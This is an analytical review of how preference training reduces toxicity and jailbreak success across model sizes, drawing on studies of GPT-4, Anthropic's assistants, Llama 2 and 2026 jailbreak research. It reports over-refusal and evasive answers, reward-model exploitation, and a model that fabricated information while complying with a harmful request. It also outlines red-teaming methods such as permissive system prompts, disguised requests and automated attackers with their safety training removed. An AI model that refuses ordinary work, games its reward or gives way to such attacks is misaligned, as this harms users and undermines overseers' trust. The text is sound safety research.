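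GPT-4 was not clearly less toxic than GPT-3.5. The two scored almost the same on toxic prompts. On non-toxic ones, the difference between 1.2% and 0.3% is about 14 prompts versus 4. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write even more toxic prompts. With the ordinary system prompt, GPT-3.5's toxicity probability was 7% and 13% on the two new sets, and GPT-4's was 17% and 19%.

The permissive system prompt removed the whole improvement. Both models became more toxic than GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts, where a base model usually writes something harmless. Toxicity probability is close to 100% for both models here, so it cannot distinguish them, but GPT-4 had the higher expected maximum toxicity.

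GPT-4 was also more toxic on average across a wider set of 33 system prompts, which ranged from plain instructions to role-play and word games. Plain instructions drew the most toxic output on average. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups. A system prompt that encouraged bias against the group raised the share of agreeing answers by 35 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 54 for GPT-4, compared with a prompt that only permitted offensive statements. *DecodingTrust* suggests that GPT-4 is more vulnerable because it follows instructions more precisely.

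This resembles the jump in obedience between the smallest InstructGPT model and the larger ones, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's number of parameters. *DecodingTrust* puts GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters and describes GPT-4 as significantly larger, but the two models also differ in training. The comparison includes no base version of GPT-4, so it cannot show how much preference training reduced that model's toxicity.

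### Newer open models

More recent open models also show a clear reduction in toxicity without being asked to be respectful. Zhang and colleagues used the *DecodingTrust* prompts to test two base models and their "Instruct" versions, which the developers had trained further to follow instructions. The percentages below are toxicity probabilities.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts, base → Instruct | Toxic prompts, base → Instruct |
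|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% → 2.6% | 98.8% → 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% → 4.7% | 99.5% → 79.3% |

Similarly, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that instruction tuning lowered the share of toxic outputs in all four Llama and Gemma models it compared with their base versions. Instruction tuning can include SFT as well as preference training, so neither study isolates the effect of preference training.

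Zhang and colleagues found that newer models are less toxic by default than their base versions. They did not try permissive system prompts, so their results don't show whether these models would still become highly toxic when instructed to, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

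## Anthropic's assistant models on fixed toxicity tests

In two papers, Anthropic tested models of the same seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the last. In the first paper, Anthropic used a classifier to score the toxicity of models that had a special prompt but no preference training. In the second, it trained the models with RLHF, but that paper's list of evaluations includes no toxicity classifier.

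The first paper found that toxic output in response to toxic prompts fell more in larger models, but this reduction came entirely from prompting. The second found that RLHF made the models less harmful according to human judges, but found no clear evidence that larger models improved more. Together, the papers support the claim that prompting reduces toxicity more in larger models, but not that preference training does.

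### The helpful, honest and harmless prompt

The prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes an assistant that tries to be helpful, polite and honest, then gives 14 sample conversations with it, followed by the user's message. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. A base model continues the text it receives, so after 14 polite conversations it is likely to produce another polite answer.

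A prompt this long takes up much of the text that the model can consider at once, which is why Anthropic developed context distillation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the procedure in detail. Half of the text came from the pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with each question and a top-rated answer laid out as a conversation. For each token, Anthropic recorded the prompted 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities for the 50 likeliest next tokens and combined all the others into a 51st category. The training minimized

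Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p is the recorded probability, q is the probability from the model in training, and the sum covers the 51 categories. Training used 350 million tokens. No one compared better and worse answers at any point, so context distillation is not a form of preference training.

### Toxicity with and without the prompt

Anthropic used 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Without the assistant prompt, toxicity rose with model size on both toxic and non-toxic openings. The prompt and context distillation lowered it by about the same amount. On toxic openings, the reduction was larger in larger models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* later described the prompt as effective against toxicity, "especially for 52B models".

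Anthropic published these scores only as graphs, so it is hard to check whether the gap also widens when measured as a ratio or a log-odds shift. Part of the widening could come from the larger models' higher starting toxicity.

Anthropic asked only the prompted and distilled models, not the plain model, for a non-toxic completion. Where a score includes that request, the difference from the plain model's score combines the effect of the request with the effect of the 14 conversations. Such a request can make a large difference, as it did for InstructGPT, which was less toxic than GPT-3 only when given one.

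Still, DeepMind saw something similar in Gopher, whose toxicity stopped rising with model size when the prompt began with a long description of a respectful assistant. Two laboratories found the effect in the same direction, using different models and training text. The likely reason is again imitation, this time of the polite assistant described in the prompt.

This effect may be limited to fixed prompts. When people attacked the models in live conversation, they got bad answers from the prompted models about as easily as from the plain ones. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* suggests that the openings in RealToxicityPrompts may be less adversarial than what people write when trying to get a bad answer.

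### Harmlessness after RLHF

For the second paper, Anthropic collected two sets of human comparisons. In the helpfulness set, which had about 118,000 comparisons, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the harmlessness set, which had about 44,000, they tried to get the model to use abusive language or help with harmful plans, and picked the more harmful answer.

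Some of the RLHF models were trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and others on helpfulness data alone. It was far easier to get harmful output from the helpfulness-only models. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the models trained on both as "significantly more harmless". This difference helps explain why InstructGPT, whose training comparisons prioritized helpfulness, was no less toxic than GPT-3 by default.

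The second paper's evidence on harm comes from several kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | Who or what judged | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness in live conversation | crowdworkers choosing between two models | several, up to 52 billion |
| Reward during training, helpfulness and harmlessness combined | reward models | all seven |
| Harmlessness score during training | a reward model | 52 billion only |
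| Ranking of held-out answers by harmfulness | the policy's own probabilities, checked against crowdworkers' choices | final model only |
| Tone towards racial and religious groups | a sentiment classifier | no size trend reported |

Only the first row has people judging harmlessness at several sizes, and it does not use fixed prompts. A crowdworker talked to two models at once and chose between their answers at each turn. Anthropic turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If one model leads another by Δ points, people should prefer it in a fraction

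1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

of comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and 200 points means 76%. Elo is a log-odds scale, but the odds are those of being preferred, not of being toxic. A model can gain 100 points by declining an insulting request more gracefully, even if neither model would have written anything abusive.

The harmlessness scores, too, appear only in a graph. The paper describes the lines for RLHF models and context-distilled models as "roughly parallel", without distinguishing between the helpfulness and harmlessness graphs. If the description holds for harmlessness, RLHF gave a similar advantage over context distillation at every size, which would be evidence against the advantage growing with model size. The paper also notes that models more than fifty times smaller than the largest improved with RLHF. Anthropic found this surprising because nearly all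 the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which look quite different from a small model's answers.

These comparisons leave out the plain base model. Anthropic started RLHF from context-distilled models and used them as the baseline, so the measured gain excludes any improvement from the distilled prompt. That improvement can't be added to the RLHF gain, because the prompt's effect is a difference in classifier scores and RLHF's effect is a difference in human preferences.

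The human judgements were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. The gaps in Elo scores between context-distilled models were smaller than those between prompted models in the first paper. Anthropic attributes this mainly to a change in how it sampled answers, and perhaps to crowdworkers having grown used to better models. The way Elo scores vary with model size can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the training.

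The reward scores show a similar pattern to the parallel lines. When Anthropic trained all seven sizes against 52-billion-parameter reward models, the reward rose at about the same rate for every size, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the policy had changed. But this reward also counts helpfulness, so a policy can raise it without becoming less toxic. Training was also less stable for the smaller models, and Anthropic had to stop some runs early.

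In one of Anthropic's tests on fixed text, RLHF did not seem to improve the model's harmlessness. The test measured how often the final model gave a higher average probability per token to whichever of two existing answers crowdworkers had judged less harmful. Anthropic suspects that the training used too many helpfulness prompts. Another possibility is that the model had learned to write a refusal that resembled neither answer, in which case its ranking of the two would be weak evidence of how it behaves.

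In the sentiment test, the model completed openings such as "The Atheist man was very". After RLHF, the completions were more positive about every racial and religious group. However, the sentiment classifier was crude. For example, it gave a score near zero to a neutral sentence about an atheist sceptical of religious dogma. Anthropic could not tell whether the differences between groups had changed.

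Anthropic later released its comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, reports that more than 200 models have been trained on it and says it is unclear how much less harmful the data makes a model.

### Harmlessness through evasion

A model can look harmless by refusing to engage. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's RLHF models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything even slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

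The way Anthropic collected its data encouraged this. An answer like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and to give it the model only has to recognize which requests to refuse. A better answer might explain why the request is harmful or try to talk the person out of it. Anthropic calls a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". Crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer at each turn, and the conversation continued from that answer, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to someone who persisted.

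Late in the training of a 52-billion-parameter model, its harmlessness score was near the top of the range found in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness score was still in the ordinary range. Anthropic concluded that it had trained the model too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. It partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Anthropic reported helpfulness and harmlessness separately so that a model could not appear successful just by being evasive. A model that refuses everything would score well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. However, the helpfulness conversations were mostly ordinary requests, so a model that helps with emails and recipes but avoids every sensitive subject could score well on both.

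Anthropic's sample answers to sensitive questions show that some evasion remained. The final model declined to name the most beautiful person. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion and then described the law in the United States. It answered in full when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. For each question, Anthropic generated 17 answers and printed the one that its reward model ranked in the middle. This limits cherry-picking of answers, but Anthropic chose these questions to illustrate the range of answers.

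Evasion can affect how the reduction changes with size because refusing takes less skill than answering well. If small models can learn to refuse almost as reliably as large ones, a toxicity classifier will give both low scores, and the reduction will look similar at every size even if only the large models give useful answers.

### The cost to small models

RLHF's effect on general ability also depended on model size. Anthropic tested the models on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of the small models and raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the two larger models did about as well as before RLHF. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which RLHF did not help the large models.

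The paper puts the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. Models trained on Python code showed the same pattern. After Anthropic gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, the small models became worse at programming and the large ones became better.

Model size may not be the only cause of the difference. People compared text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from feedback on text unlike their own. The multiple-choice format also tended to favour large models and penalize small ones, which could exaggerate the difference.

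This loss of ability makes a small model's toxicity score harder to interpret. If RLHF damages the model's writing, the score may fall because the output has become short, vague or off topic, as may have happened with OpenAI's SFT model. To protect a small model's abilities, a developer might also train it more gently than a large one, and so remove less toxicity.

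## Human red teaming of RLHF models at three sizes

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic had people attack four kinds of model in live conversation, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Unlike a test with fixed prompts, this let attackers try something else when an attempt failed. The attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. Scores from a reward model improved with size only for the RLHF models, which Anthropic had trained to earn high scores of the same kind. Later papers often cite the study as evidence that larger models are harder to attack, which is a broader claim than these findings support.

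### The attackers and the models

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. They had instructions to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to stay on one topic per conversation and to avoid obvious profanity. At each turn, the attacker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end of each, the attacker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic assigned the models at random, and the attackers didn't know which one they had.

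| Model | How it works | Attacks at 2.7 billion | Attacks at 13 billion | Attacks at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | base model with one sample conversation in front | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | base model with 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Best of 16 | the prompted model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
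| RLHF | the prompted model after training to raise a reward model's score | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received far more attacks than the others because Anthropic used those conversations to train the reward models. The plain model is a base model with one sample conversation, which it needs to behave like an assistant. Unlike most red teaming studies, this one therefore has a nearly untouched version and an RLHF version at each of several sizes, all attacked by the same group of people.

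Anthropic trained a reward model at each of the three sizes and paired it with the policy of the same size, whereas OpenAI had used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for every InstructGPT policy. Anthropic's largest and smallest RLHF models differ in both policy size and reward model size, so comparing them mixes the two effects.

The paper's "harmlessness score" is the reward model's output. The name is a simplification, because Anthropic trained the reward models to predict both harmlessness and helpfulness.

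### Two measures, two answers

By the attackers' own ratings, the prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, and the best-of-16 models were the hardest. Model size made no clear difference for any of the four types. This surprised Anthropic, because its earlier work had usually found more toxic output from larger models.

For the other measure, a reward model scored each of the assistant's answers in light of the conversation up to that point, with higher scores for less harmful answers. Anthropic kept the lowest score from each conversation, which is the score of the worst answer. The average of these minimum scores rose with model size for the RLHF models and stayed roughly flat for the other three types. Using each conversation's mean score instead made no significant difference.

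The gap between the plain and RLHF models widened with model size when measured by the reward model's scores, but there is no clear sign of this in the attackers' own judgments.

The paper's abstract leaves out this disagreement. It says that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale", which is true of only one of the two measures. Later papers simplify the finding further. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of automated attacks on language models, cites it as suggesting that larger models are harder to red team and does not mention RLHF. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues are more careful in one passage of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), where they call the correlation with size weak and note that there are only three sizes. But in another passage, they too write that the study found larger models generally harder to red team. Three of Anthropic's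 four model types showed no such trend on either measure.

Attacks that the crowdworkers rated as more successful tended to have lower harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating. Harmlessness scores could improve while the attackers' ratings stay flat for several reasons. The scores are continuous, so they can reflect a change from a very harmful answer to a somewhat harmful one, even if the attacker would count both as a success. A larger model might also refuse more often but give more harmful answers when it complies, because it writes more competently. Those two changes could cancel out in the attackers' ratings. The reward model may also have overstated the improvement.

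### Why only the RLHF models improved

Anthropic judged the RLHF models by the kind of score it had trained them to maximize, and acknowledges in a footnote that they should do well on this measure by design. Scores rose with model size, but human ratings did not. The larger models may have been better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes, or they may have really improved in ways that the human ratings were too coarse to detect.

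The best-of-16 models provide a partial check on whether a shared judge or a better reward model is enough to make scores rise with size. Reward models chose their answers too, so they had the same advantage as the RLHF models when a reward model judged them. Their reward models also grew with size, as those of the RLHF models did. Their scores stayed flat, which suggests that neither factor is enough.

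This check would fail if the best-of-16 models had no room to improve. They were already the hardest to attack at 2.7 billion parameters, and Anthropic's impression was that this was because they were evasive. An evasive answer from a model of any size may get close to the maximum score under attack.

The comparison suggests that the trend comes from the RLHF training itself. Best-of-16 applies the same amount of selection at every size, because it always keeps two answers out of 16. The effect of RLHF depends on how far the training moves the policy and whether it goes well. At 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, the RLHF models were easier to attack than the best-of-16 models. At 52 billion, the two had the same harmlessness score. The RLHF models' scores may therefore rise with size because the smaller models fell short of the harmlessness their own reward models could already select from 16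 answers, while the largest reached it.

Small models might fall short because they learn less from the same feedback, which would be a real effect of size, or because their training went badly. Anthropic had found RLHF less stable in its smaller models and had stopped some runs early. With only one RLHF model at each size, a bad run at 2.7 billion parameters would look like an effect of size.

The prompt is easier to rule out as the source of RLHF's gain. RLHF started from prompted models, but prompting alone gave no protection against live attackers at any size, although it had worked on Anthropic's fixed toxicity tests. At 52 billion parameters, the prompted model scored as slightly more harmful than the plain one, so RLHF's gain at that size is a little larger when measured from the prompted model.

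To separate the other explanations, Anthropic would have had to train a small policy against the large reward model and a large policy against the small one, then score both with a judge that wasn't used in training. Anthropic notes that policies and reward models of different sizes can be combined, and calls its choice to match them arbitrary. It matched them to study scale more systematically, but as a result the study can't show whether the policy or the reward model was responsible.

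### How reliable the human ratings are

Since the human ratings are the only measure independent of the training, their quality matters. Anthropic had three reviewers reread 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size, and rate their success on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, was 0.32 for the three reviewers and the original attacker. It is calculated as

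κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When Anthropic reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), kappa rose to 0.49. Without the original attacker, it was 0.55. If a third of attacks count as successes, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 77% of the time, when chance alone would give 56%. Anthropic describes this as poor to fair agreement.

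Disagreement of this kind makes real differences between models look smaller. If raters often mistake failed attacks for successful ones and vice versa, a model that resists more attacks will get an average rating closer to the other models' averages. The flat human ratings are therefore weaker evidence against a trend than one would expect from the number of attacks.

Still, a large trend should have been visible. A rating between 0 and 4 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, so if all attacks were independent, the difference in average rating between the smallest and largest RLHF models would have a standard error of at most 0.054. But the attacks were not independent, because about 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of them. Some attackers were also much better than others. A few used templates that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, which produced many similar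 attacks with little effort.

To check whether differences between attackers could have produced its results, Anthropic fitted a linear mixed-effects model. This statistical model predicted each measure from the language model's size, its type and the interaction between the two, with a separate baseline for each attacker. It also adjusted for the recruitment platform and for how harmful the attacker's stated plan was. The interaction matters most here because it captures whether the effect of size differs between RLHF models and the others. The main results held for both measures, so they are unlikely to be explained by skilled attackers being assigned to the smaller RLHF models more often. The analysis can't correct for a judge that favours RLHF answers, because adjusting for the attacker doesn't change the scores.

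### Harmful answers that remained

RLHF and best-of-16 selection both raised the typical harmlessness score, but many conversations with each still contained answers that scored very low. In one conversation that Anthropic published, the RLHF model went along with a harmful request for several turns, making up information, before it refused. Anthropic's staff also found attacks that do not appear in the crowdworkers' data, including one that got the RLHF model to write freely in the style of an abusive web forum.

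Harm in this study covers much more than toxicity. Anthropic did not define it and let each attacker decide what counted as harmful. When reviewers labelled the 1,000 reread attacks by topic, the five most common labels were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Of these, attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often. In the full dataset, attempts to get advice on committing violence seemed to work better than attempts to get offensive language.

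A polite explanation of how to cheat someone counts as a successful attack, but a toxicity classifier would probably not flag it. RLHF could therefore have reduced abusive language more in the larger models without much change in the overall rate of successful attacks. Anthropic did not break down success by topic and model size together, so the published results cannot show whether this happened.

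### Size and resistance in later studies

Most later work replaces human attackers with automated ones and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that these rates are often not a sound basis for deciding which system is safer. A rate has a definite meaning only if the researchers specify which attacks they sample from and what counts as success. Two studies that differ on either point can reach opposite conclusions about size without contradicting each other. Hardly any of the later studies include a base model at each size, so they measure how well models resist attack after training but not how much the training contributed.

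*HarmBench* tested 33 models with 18 kinds of attack. Within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, it found no correlation between size and attack success. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training data and methods matter far more than size. *HarmBench* counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker asked, even badly, so small models do not look safe just because they are incompetent. The exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where only actual reproduction counted. The largest models did worse on these, probably because the small ones could not recall the text.

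Howe and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI tested the effect of size more directly. They turned base models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then measured how often an attack could flip a correct label. Even tiny models can do most of these tasks, so the test is fair across a more than thousandfold range of sizes. Without safety training, larger models were often but not reliably more resistant. On movie reviews, attack success fell from nearly 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

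*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same project, found that chance differences between training runs could have a larger effect than doubling model size, and sometimes a larger effect than increasing it tenfold. Anthropic had only one RLHF model at each size, so such differences could have affected its comparison between sizes.

The trend was steadier for safety-trained models. Qwen2.5's Instruct versions, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, became more resistant with every step up in size when attacked on a set of harmful questions. Howe and colleagues counted only the questions that a model had refused before the attack, which were 56% of the set for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. This probably favours the small models, because it leaves out the questions they had already failed to refuse, so it is unlikely to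 have created the trend. However, the developer has not fully disclosed how it trained each size, and the training may have differed.

Howe and colleagues also ran safety training on the classifiers. They attacked a model, added the attacked examples with their correct labels to its training data, and repeated the process. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, though each round took more computation. Small and large models improved in proportion, and where large models started with a lead, they kept it but did not widen it. This fits an effect that is about equally strong at every size better than one that grows with size. However, training classifiers to ignore a tampered ending is very different from training chatbots not to insult people.

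### Attackers stronger or weaker than the model

Anthropic's study varied the target models but not the attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using language models as the attackers. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to attack, and tested them against up to 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. The researchers measured the models' ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

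More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets gave way less often. The gap between the two predicted the result better than the attacker's ability alone. Attack success fell gradually as the target's exam score approached the attacker's, then dropped quickly once the target was ahead. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit(attack success rate) = k · [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

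where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Taking the median across most of their targets, they estimated k as 1.73 and b as −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 38%, on 31% against an equal, and on 7% against a target that scores 82%.

If the same relationship holds for people, human red teaming should become less effective as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues predict this decline by assigning human attackers a fixed exam score of 89.8%. This is the weakest part of the work, because people learn from earlier successes and share what they find, and the researchers acknowledge that the four attack programs do not cover everything a human might try. An exam score is also a rough measure of skill at manipulation, although attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social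 science parts of the exam.

This relationship suggests another reason why Anthropic's human ratings were flat. In 2022, even the 52-billion-parameter model was far less capable than the people attacking it. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, attack success changes slowly when the attacker is much more capable than the target, so a moderately more capable target would be only slightly harder to attack. The comparison is loose because one short conversation with a crowdworker is a much weaker attack than the best of 25 automated attempts.

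Safety training can also override the relationship. Four early Llama models with preference training (Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 8 billion) resisted much stronger attackers than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the reason is unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2-Chat refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

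Capability also differs from size, since a newer model can outscore an older one of the same size because it had better data or longer training. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public competition to break AI agents, found no reliable connection between capability and resistance to attack. It describes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger than GPT-4o, but the difference in their resistance was far from proportional.

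### Results from 2026

Chance differences between training runs also affect small models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same corpus. They gave every model the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by DPO. Each size had three separate pretraining runs, and each run went through this later training four times with the examples in a different order, making 12 models per size. They tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise.

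| Parameters | Correlation, same pretraining run | Correlation, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 |

At all three sizes, nearly the same jailbreaks worked on two models from the same pretraining run, while the overlap was noticeably smaller for models from different runs. Of 91 attack templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same corpus in different runs. These comparisons measure which jailbreaks work, not how often they work, so they don't show whether resistance changes with size.

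Chang and colleagues also measured how much resistance to jailbreaks varies among models of the same size. They gave the same treatment to 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different corpora. The choice of corpus accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked. The rest was effectively chance, with 32% due to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in later training.

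Surveys of released models mostly find that larger ones are somewhat more resistant to attacks and harmful instructions, with many exceptions. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, which could be chance with so few models (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 30.8% against a Llama model less than half its size. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested whether models would comply with harmful instructions for a care robot, and found a correlation of −0.36 between size and violations across 46 open models. Release date was a better predictor, at −0.61 across all 72 models tested, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from newer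 training.

Google's Gemma 3 family shows the opposite trend. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe answers was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. When asked how to pressure a colleague into taking the blame for a mistake, the smallest model refused, while the largest gave a script with a strong disclaimer.

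The preference training method can also change the trend. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the preference pairs in stages. At three sizes of Qwen3, models trained with the staged version gave fewer harmful answers, and its advantage grew with size. Model family mattered at least as much as size. On a larger set of preference data, the staged version's harmful response rate was 35.3 points lower than standard DPO's for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only 6.6 points lower for a Llama 3 model of the same size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families, even across sizes and generations.

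Some of the apparent benefit of size also depends on whether attack success is measured in percentage points or log-odds. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) gave twelve models harmful requests, first stated plainly and then disguised. The disguise raised attack success by 59 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and by much less for large models. But in log-odds, the increase was between 1.7 and 2.9 for every model, averaging 2.3 for small models and 2.0 for large ones. An increase of 2.3 in log-odds raises a 30% success rate to 81% but a 2% rate to only 17%. The large models were safer mainly because their attack success rate was lower before the requests were disguised.

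The remaining difference between small and large models is too uncertain to interpret. Plain requests succeeded only 1.8% to 3.4% of the time against most of the large models. At such low rates, a few mistakes by the automated judge change the log-odds greatly. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of safe answers, every apparent success against the best models could be an error.

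## Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Meta published toxicity rates for Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Unlike InstructGPT, Llama 2-Chat had extensive training aimed specifically at unsafe prompts. This training brought the chat models' toxicity rates on ToxiGen to almost exactly zero at every size, so the reduction at each size nearly equals the base model's rate. The chat models differ from one another on harder tests, but those tests didn't include the base models.

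### Meta's safety training, step by step

Meta chose not to filter abusive text out of the pretraining data. It wanted the base models to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and feared that heavy filtering would also remove text about some demographic groups. According to *Llama 2*, a classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. Each document's score was an average over its lines, so a long page with one abusive paragraph could still score low.

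For supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw unsafe answers, then wrote safe answers to them. One prompt was a request for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator's answer was a refusal. Meta stopped after a few thousand of these demonstrations because the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than most annotators.

Annotators then wrote additional risky prompts and picked the safer of two model answers. In 18% of these comparisons, only the preferred answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

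Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. It combined them as follows:

R = R_safety, if the prompt is tagged as risky or R_safety < 0.15

R = R_helpfulness, otherwise

An abusive answer to a prompt tagged as risky therefore earned no reward for being helpful. InstructGPT lacked this protection because its single reward model learned from rankings that put helpfulness first. The 0.15 threshold was meant to catch unsafe answers to other prompts. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

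Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF. The early ones relied on rejection sampling, which here included fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers and so changed the model itself. Later training added PPO.

Meta also used context distillation on risky prompts, sometimes adding a template for the type of risk to the safety instruction. Context distillation could make a good answer vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

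To measure the effect of the safety data, Meta trained six variants on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the variant with no safety data wrote insults, the 25% variant objected but offered some mild jokes, and the 50% variant refused. The safety examples, rather than preference training in general, therefore probably account for much of Llama 2-Chat's improvement. However, Meta scored the answers with its own reward model, and the experiment did not compare model sizes.

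### Training differences between the sizes

Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter chat model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on that model's selected answers. The small models therefore learned partly by copying the largest, as Anthropic's small models did in context distillation. This probably made the chat models more alike than if each had learned from its own answers. Meta left the effect of this copying for later study.

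Meta also varied the KL penalty, setting β to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The larger models were therefore penalized less for moving away from their starting point during PPO. Even a clear trend with size could come from the training settings.

### ToxiGen rates before and after training

| Parameters | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2-Chat | Reduction |
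|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% | 21.25 points |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% | 26.10 points |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% | 21.17 points |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% | 24.59 points |

The reduction is largest at 13 billion parameters and smallest at 34 billion because the base rates are highest and lowest at those sizes. It is larger at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion but smaller than at 13 billion, so the apparent trend depends on which models are compared. The series cannot show whether the training worked better in larger models, and ratios or log-odds don't help because two of the final rates are zero.

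In the results for individual groups, the only non-zero toxicity rates for the chat models were 0.11% for Asian people and 0.17% for people with physical disabilities at 34 billion parameters, and 0.16% for women at 70 billion. Each rate is consistent with one toxic output, given roughly 600 to 900 prompts per group and 10,000 per model. If so, three outputs account for all the differences between the chat models.

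With 10,000 outputs per model, the base rates would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so their rises and falls across model sizes are probably not sampling noise. The 13-billion-parameter base model was also more toxic than the 7-billion-parameter one for all 13 groups.

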